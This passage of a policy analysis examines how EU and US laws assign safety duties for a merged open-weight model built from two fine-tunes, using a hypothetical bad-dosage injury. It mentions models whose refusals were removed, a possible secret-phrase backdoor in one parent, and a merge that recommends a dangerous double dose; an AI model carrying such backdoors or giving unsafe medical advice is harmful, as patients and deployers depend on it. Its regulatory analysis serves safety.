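If the company sells an app that contains M, it will have to check that third-party components, including open-source ones that nobody sells, don't compromise the app's security. If it finds a vulnerability in a component, it must tell whoever maintains it. It must also draw up a software bill of materials covering at least the top-level dependencies. That would probably include M, but a minimal bill could leave out A and B, which are one level down.

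The Act excludes products covered by the EU's medical device rules and mostly excludes services that people use only through a website. It also defines software as computer code, and a file of weights doesn't clearly fit that definition. A backdoor in B that let an attacker take control of the app would more easily count as a vulnerability than a tendency to give bad advice would.

The Act has lighter duties for "open-source software stewards", which are organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with authorities, but can't be fined. A foundation that maintained a base model might qualify, but the hobbyist can't, because a steward has to be a legal entity and not a private individual. Hosting software on an open repository doesn't by itself count as putting it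 on the market, so Hugging Face has no manufacturer's duties for M.

The rule on substantial modification suits merges better than the one in the Product Liability Directive. A commercial modifier normally has duties only for the part it changed, but its duties cover the whole product if the change affects the whole product's security. A business that sold M would struggle to argue that the merge affected only part of the model, because it averaged every weight.

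### Derivatives in California and New York

The United States has no general federal statute on AI models, so M falls mainly under ordinary negligence and product liability law, which varies by state. California and New York have passed laws for the largest models. The table compares how these laws and SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, treat derivatives.

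| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Main duties | Safety plan, safeguards and ability to shut the model down | Published safety framework, transparency reports and incident reports | Similar to California's |
| Small modifications by others | Original developer stayed responsible | No separate duties | No separate duties for merges |
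| When a modifier took over | At 3 × 10²⁵ operations and over $10 million | Only if its own training passes 10²⁶ operations | Much as in California |
| Status | Never became law | In force since January 2026 | Applies from January 2027 |

SB 1047 dealt with derivatives most directly. Its definition of a "covered model derivative" included copies with small fine-tunes and copies changed in other ways after training, so it would have covered merges. The bill required the original developer to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing critical harm, such as mass casualties. It also required the developer to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace a derivative's actions back to the model. No other law in this comparison contains this tracing duty, and a developer of open weights would have struggled to meet it.

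SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, dropped the idea. It counts later fine-tuning towards a model's total compute, but someone who modifies a model becomes a "frontier developer" only if they use more than 10²⁶ operations themselves. Its most extensive duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A hobbyist who merged two fine-tunes of a covered model would have no duties under the law.

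New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, but it had no equivalent provision for merged models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after she and legislators agreed on changes that brought it closer to California's law.

None of the three would have covered M, because training its base model took about 1/160 of the 10²⁶-operation threshold. In his veto message, Newsom objected to this kind of threshold, arguing that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as the ones SB 1047 covered.

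Federal pre-emption could still override the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a legislative proposal to override them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so pre-emption depends on Congress or the courts. Pre-emption would change little for M unless Congress also blocked negligence and product liability claims, the only state rules likely to reach it.

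### Who owes what for M

In the table, we assume that the hobbyist and B's maker act non-commercially, that the medical team might act commercially, and that the company sells its product in the EU. Neither of the two state laws puts duties on any of them for M.

| Party | EU AI Act | Product Liability Directive | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the base | Copyright policy and training summary for the base, plus documentation unless the open-source exemption applies; no clear duty for M | Possibly liable as a component maker if it supplied the base commercially | Manufacturer's duties if it supplied the base commercially; possibly a steward's duties otherwise |
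| Medical team (A) | None, because its fine-tune is far below one third | Possibly liable for defects in A if it supplied A commercially | Manufacturer's duties only if it supplied A commercially |
| B's maker | None, for the same reason | Probably none | None |
| Hobbyist | Almost certainly none | Probably none, but national negligence law applies | None |
| Host | None as a model provider; must handle reports of illegal content under the Digital Services Act | Normally none | None for hosting alone |
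| Company | Tell users they are dealing with AI and mark its output; high-risk duties from December 2027 if it uses M for emergency triage | Liable for defects in the whole product, including those that came from M | Check components, handle vulnerabilities and list top-level dependencies, unless the product is a medical device or only a website |

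## Who should bear safety obligations

Suppose the company puts M into an app that answers patients' questions about their medicines. A patient who has missed a dose of a blood thinner asks whether to take two tablets the next day. Model A would have referred the patient to a pharmacist. M, which has only half of the medical team's changes, recommends the double dose, and the patient has a serious bleed.

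Under European law, the company would probably have to compensate the patient, while the hobbyist had no clear duty to test M or name its parent models. The developer of the base model, the hobbyist, Hugging Face and the company all had some influence over what reached the patient, so lawmakers could set stricter rules for any of them.

### Four tests for placing a duty

Before placing a duty on a party, a lawmaker can ask whether that party controls the risk, can learn about it, and can afford to act or pay compensation, and whether a regulator or an injured person can find that party.

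| | Controls the risk? | Can know of it? | Can afford to act or pay? | Can be found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Only until release | Common kinds of change, but not each merge | Usually | Yes |
| Modifier | Yes, for the merge itself | Yes, by testing the result | Often not | Often not |
| Host | Controls what it lists, labels and removes | Only what uploaders declare or scans detect | Automated checks, yes; full tests of every model, no | Yes |
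| Deployer | Controls the use and the checks around the model | Knows the use, but perhaps not the parents | Usually, because it earns from the product | Yes |

None of the four parties passes every test, but few duties need a party that does. Whoever compensates the patient needs money and a known address, and can buy insurance against faults it didn't cause. Recording M's parents requires knowing what they are, but hardly any money. Assigning duties one at a time is therefore easier than choosing a single responsible party.

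### The original developer

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three ways for the EU and the UK to deal with risky modifications. Governments could regulate modifiers directly, require original developers to guard against modification, or pass no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and clearer negligence law.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now for both original developers and those who modify their models. When governments regulate original developers, the researchers want them to require those developers to identify which modifications could raise risk to an unacceptable level and to add safeguards where feasible. They would have governments regulate modifiers only if modified models still caused enough harm to justify it.

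Original developers are a sensible place to start because they are few, well funded and easy to find. But many of the measures that Williams and colleagues list only work if the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, where it can vet customers, monitor what they train on, limit the amount of training and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. The developer of M's base can do none of this after release, and Williams and colleagues accept that many of these duties would be impractical for open models. The developer can still test the model before release, leave a safety margin, publish the model's limitations and write licence terms.

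The developer of a base model cannot test every merge. A base model with 1,000 public fine-tunes has 499,500 possible two-parent merges, even with a single merging method and coefficient. But the developer can test the kinds of change people are likely to make, such as merging in a fine-tune with its refusals removed, as Ma, Shi and colleagues did.

The developer could also assess the base model as if its safeguards had already been removed. This is probably the most useful duty for a developer of open weights, because it doesn't depend on predicting what modifiers will do. Williams and colleagues suggest exempting modifiers if the developer has shown that the model can't pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards. The assessment suits extreme risks, such as help with biological weapons, but a small base model could easily pass it and still end up in a merge that gives bad advice about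 blood thinners.

If developers had to answer for everything that modifiers did, some would stop releasing weights. In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert argues that a government should be able to block a release only if there is clear evidence that the release would make mass-casualty or comparable harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model was that dangerous, but expected that one eventually would be. Buytaert also reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, supports mandatory safety testing for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

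### The modifier

The hobbyist chose the parent models and the coefficient, and was the first to have the merged model. An hour of testing it with questions about medicines might have exposed the problem, and a different parent or coefficient might have fixed it. Williams and colleagues note that a modifier with access to the weights may be better able to find and reduce risks than one who fine-tunes a model through an online service.

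They sketch a scheme for regulating modifiers if it becomes necessary. A modifier would have duties only if the original model was itself regulated and one of two further conditions applied:

- The modifier had intentionally or knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards.
- The modifier had some other reason to believe that the change could have created an unacceptable risk. Signs of this might include a warning from the original developer, much better performance on tasks in high-risk fields, or heavy use of compute.

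The modifier would then have to register with a regulator, describe the change and its purpose, and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had dealt with the risk.

The hobbyist would probably have no duties under this scheme. If the law regulated only the most powerful models, M's base, with 7 billion weights, would fall outside it. If the law covered all general-purpose models, the hobbyist's duties would depend on what they knew. M inherited B's weakened safeguards, but a hobbyist who was unaware of them would not have knowingly changed any safeguards. The scheme is better suited to someone who deliberately removes the refusals from a leading model than to someone who carelessly merges two small ones.

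A stricter rule might not change the hobbyist's behaviour either. Suppose a €5,000 test would prevent a 5% chance of a €1 million injury. The expected harm is €50,000, so the test is well worth the money, and a company that could lose the full €1 million has good reason to pay for it. A hobbyist with €20,000 in savings can lose at most that much, so the expected loss is only €1,000, or €100 if there is a one-in-ten chance of being identified. Lawyers call people with too little money to pay a court award "judgment-proof", and the threat of being sued gives them little reason to take care.

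Open-source developers also object to imposing duties on volunteers. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) defends the freedom to use, study, modify and share technology without asking the rights holder for permission. Compulsory registration or testing would require volunteers to satisfy a regulator instead. A volunteer who earns nothing from a merge won't spend €5,000 on testing it and will probably keep it private, so the public would lose a free model and whatever others might have learned from it.

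Williams and colleagues also warn that compliance costs often fall hardest on small firms, and that some modifiers might ignore the rules if they thought enforcement unlikely. Heavy obligations could therefore drive away careful volunteers who use their real names, while anonymous ones carried on. Buytaert adds that rules only the largest labs can meet could shield those labs from competition without necessarily making anyone safer.

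These are good arguments against making every volunteer register or run expensive tests. They are much weaker arguments against making volunteers name a merged model's parents, because the hobbyist's MergeKit file already lists the parents and copying their names takes a minute.

There is also little evidence so far to justify heavier duties. Williams and colleagues call verifiable cases of modifiers causing concrete harm "surprisingly scarce", possibly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. News reports also tend to focus on the misuse rather than on whether anyone had modified the underlying model. Better records of parentage would also help investigators find out whether a harmful model was a merge and what went into it.

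Williams and colleagues also look at how other industries regulate modifications. A company that wants to modify a certified aircraft in the US or the EU needs a supplemental certificate, which covers the effect on the whole aircraft as well as the new part. Assessing the whole product suits merging too, because merging can change every weight. But the hobbyist has no customers from whom to recover the cost of testing, as an aviation company does.

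EU food law is a better fit for volunteers. It requires each food business to know who supplied its ingredients and which businesses it sold its products to. The hobbyist can easily meet the first requirement by naming A and B, but can't meet the second because anyone can download M without giving the hobbyist a name. Warning later users would therefore have to be mostly the host's job.

### What should trigger a modifier's duty

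A law that places heavier duties on some modifiers needs a way to pick them out. The table compares five possible triggers.

| Trigger | Advantage | Weakness | Would it cover the hobbyist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used | Usually easy to measure | Misses cheap changes that remove safeguards | No |
| Measured change in behaviour | Closest to the actual risk | Someone has to test the model first | Yes, if the tests cover the right behaviour |
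| Removal of safeguards | Targets a change that clearly adds risk | Misses accidental losses if the rule requires intent | Only if the hobbyist knew about B's safeguards |
| Number of users | Reflects how many people the model could harm | Known only after the model has spread | Not at upload |
| Commercial use | Finds people who can pay | Misses harmful models that people give away | No, but it would cover the company |

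Williams and colleagues compare 15 possible criteria, including versions of the first three in the table but not the last two. Their closest criterion to those two is the size of the modifier's business, which they consider easy to measure but a poor guide to risk.

Compute is the worst trigger for safety obligations on merges. Williams and colleagues suggest that a threshold might start at 10% of the compute that brings an original model under regulation. For the EU's general-purpose models, that would be 10²² operations, about half a trillion times what the hobbyist used. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because M uses about 14 billion operations to generate one token, and the whole merge took only about as much compute as generating a token and a half.

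Measuring behaviour works better in principle, but the modifier has to test the model to find out whether the duty applies. The tests have to cover refusals as well as ability. One solution is for the host to run a short screening test and ask for more evidence only if the model does badly.

The safeguards trigger would be easier to apply if it depended on the parent models instead of the modifier's intentions. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face lists over 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024. Their makers have edited the weights to remove refusals. A rule could require tests of any merge with a declared abliterated parent. The host could apply it automatically, without investigating what the hobbyist knew. But some makers would stop advertising the missing refusals to avoid the rule, and the rule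 would miss B if B's card described only a role-play model.

User numbers are more useful for increasing a duty over time than for starting one. For example, a host might ask for test results once a merge passes 10,000 downloads. Downloads are an imperfect measure of users, because a model downloaded once can run in an app that a million people use, and people can pass on copies that the host never counts.

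Commercial use is a weak indicator of how dangerous a model is, but an obligation based on it would fall on someone with income from the model and usually a legal address. It would also exempt volunteers. A sensible rule might require modifiers to test a merged model if they sell it or if a declared parent has had its refusals removed. Other modifiers would only have to name the parents.

### The host

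Australia already places duties on hosts. A standard published in June 2024 on the Federal Register of Legislation (2024) regulates a wide range of online services. One category is the "model distribution platform", which makes machine learning models available and lets users upload them (*Fact sheet registration DIS Standard*, 2024, from eSafety, the country's online safety regulator). Such a platform may have to enforce policies against misuse, provide reporting tools, respond promptly to reports, and deter people from using it to share child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material (eSafety, *Log 200 Document Set*, 2026).

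In November 2025, eSafety (2025) compared hosts such as Hugging Face to app stores, called them "gatekeepers" of AI models, and announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after the regulator raised compliance concerns. The policy recorded in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026) requires uploaders to "take appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that people will use their content to generate either kind of material. SBS's *Deepfake 'nudify' services used by thousands of Australians blocked by government* reports that Hugging Face must enforce the terms when it learns of breaches or risk fines of up to A$49.5 million.

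This arrangement solves two of the problems with regulating the hobbyist directly. Hugging Face can remove a model or suspend an account without knowing the uploader's real name or suing anyone. The terms also apply to every uploader, however little compute they used and whether or not they earn money. But the terms cover only two kinds of material, so they wouldn't have required the hobbyist to check M's advice on medicines. The quoted clause also doesn't specify which steps are appropriate for a merge.

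The main objection to giving hosts more duties is the number of models. Hugging Face had over 2.9 million in July 2026 (Bouchaud and Semenzin, *Unmoderated by Design*, 2026). No company could thoroughly test all of them, and a host that risked a fine for every mistake would probably remove many harmless models to be safe.

Hosts also struggle with the duties they already have. After Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* identified models that broke Hugging Face's rules, Hugging Face removed only some of them. Its *Moderation* page explains that reporting a model opens a public discussion. That works for a complaint about a missing licence, but someone who reported a backdoor in B this way would alert attackers before the hobbyist and the company could respond.

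Strict rules at one host can also push models to another. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing AI models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users then organised to copy the models to Hugging Face. The same could happen to merges if only one host demanded safety tests. A requirement to name the parent models would probably drive away fewer people, because it takes little effort and doesn't ban anything.

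Hosts can automate some checks with little computing time. Besides making the parent field compulsory, Hugging Face could run a short refusal test on each upload. With 500 prompts and 300 tokens per answer, testing M would take about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, or perhaps five minutes on one graphics processor. At that rate, testing all 12,799 merges that Chen and colleagues counted would take about 1,070 hours of processor time, though larger models would need more. A fixed test would miss weaknesses like those of the Gemma merge, so the host should present the result as a warning sign, not as proof of safety.

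A host has more control when it also runs the models, as Hugging Face does in its Spaces. Bouchaud and Semenzin had a language model examine the code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% showed evidence of checks on the output, and none checked what users submitted. The researchers also ran their own image-editing Spaces for a week, without generating anything. Of the 1,081 requests users submitted, 73% were sexual.

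These figures aren't about merges, and the language model may have misread some of the code. They still matter for dividing duties because a Space runs on the host's infrastructure, where the host could add checks. A host should therefore have some of a deployer's duties for Spaces. Brandstätter (2026) reported in July that the European Commission was examining the findings.

### The deployer

A model can write a command that deletes a database, but Buytaert points out that the command does nothing unless the product has permission to run it.

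The company could have protected the patient in the same way, by sending every question about doses to a pharmacist or checking M's answers against a table of approved doses. Either measure could have worked even if the base developer, the hobbyist and the host had all been careless. The company also knew that patients would use the app and was earning money from them.

The main objection is that the company may not have known where M came from and might have believed M was simply a medical model with good test scores. But the company could have asked M several hundred questions about common medicines without knowing its parents, and could have chosen a better-documented model if the answers or the records worried it.

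However, the company can't find some faults on its own. If B had a backdoor triggered only by a secret phrase, ordinary questions about medicines wouldn't reveal it. The company would need a warning from someone who knew about B, and a record connecting B to M.

Heavy duties could also push small companies towards large providers of closed models, because those providers can offer more paperwork. Buytaert warns that this could leave organisations dependent on a few suppliers whose systems they can't inspect. Scaling the duty to the risk of each use would limit the problem. An app that suggests names for pets needs far less testing than one that gives advice about blood thinners.

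### The patient's case under each allocation

The table applies each allocation to the patient's bleed, with the main safety duty on one party at a time.

| Party with the main duty | What it would probably have done | Would that have prevented the bleed? |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Tested the base for extreme risks with its safeguards removed | Very unlikely, because those tests don't cover medicine doses |
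| Hobbyist | Tested M, kept it private or ignored the rule | Only if the hobbyist obeyed the rule |
| Host | Required the names of A and B and run a short refusal test | Possibly, if the company saw a warning and acted on it |
| Company | Tested M on dose questions or referred them to a pharmacist | Probably |

The company had the strongest reason to prevent this injury, since it could lose customers and face a large claim. The base developer had little reason to think about blood thinners. The hobbyist could have caught the problem earlier than the company but had very little to lose by not checking.

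A different harm would change the answer. If a criminal downloads M and uses it at home to write fraudulent emails, no company is deploying the model, so a duty on deployers wouldn't help. The criminal is responsible for deliberate misuse, as Buytaert argues, but may be as hard to find as the hobbyist. The host could remove M, but people who had already downloaded it would still have their copies. If M could help someone build a weapon, the base developer's tests before release would matter most.

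If model B had a backdoor, its maker would be the obvious person to blame, but might also be the attacker. The next best chance of preventing harm would lie with whoever discovered the backdoor and with the host, which could pass on the warning.

### Duties that can be split

Buytaert proposes making model creators responsible for testing and release, distributors for provenance and file integrity, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. Buytaert compares this to road safety, where carmakers must meet safety standards, drivers need licences, and in many US states an injured person can sue a bar that served a visibly drunk driver.

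The list omits people who modify models. By Buytaert's principle, the hobbyist should count as a model creator because they decided what went into M and whether to release it. But that would give a volunteer the same kind of duty as the company that trained the base model. A separate, lighter duty for volunteers would fit the principle better, because the hobbyist controlled the merge but not the original training.

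Some duties can be split without leaving a gap because each party can do its part alone and someone else can check it. For example, to record M's parent models, the hobbyist names them, the host refuses an incomplete form, and the company keeps a copy.

Responsibility for warnings can also be split. Anyone who finds a fault in A reports it to the host, the host passes the warning along the declared links from A to M, and the company subscribes to notices about M and acts on them. The warning then reaches the company even if the hobbyist has lost interest in M.

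Responsibility for testing is harder to divide. If the law required both the hobbyist and the company to make sure M was safe, each might assume the other had done it. The company might also rely on old test results for A. One party therefore needs to be responsible by default, and for a product that should be the company. It could use another party's test results if they came from tests of the same file and covered its own use. The hobbyist would have to test M only under the narrower triggers, such as selling it or using a parent with its refusals removed.

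Compensation should also start with one party, so that the patient doesn't have to work out whether the wrong dose came from A, B or the merge before making a claim. The company could pay the patient in full and then try to recover some of the money from any commercial supplier whose fault it could prove. It would probably recover nothing from the hobbyist, so it would have a good reason to check M carefully or buy insurance before launching the app.

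Even this division wouldn't reliably catch a hobbyist who lied about M's parents, and it would do little about someone who ran M privately to cause harm. Lineage checks on the weights could catch some of these lies. The main protection against private misuse would be the base developer's assessment before release, which would have to assume that somebody would eventually remove the safeguards.
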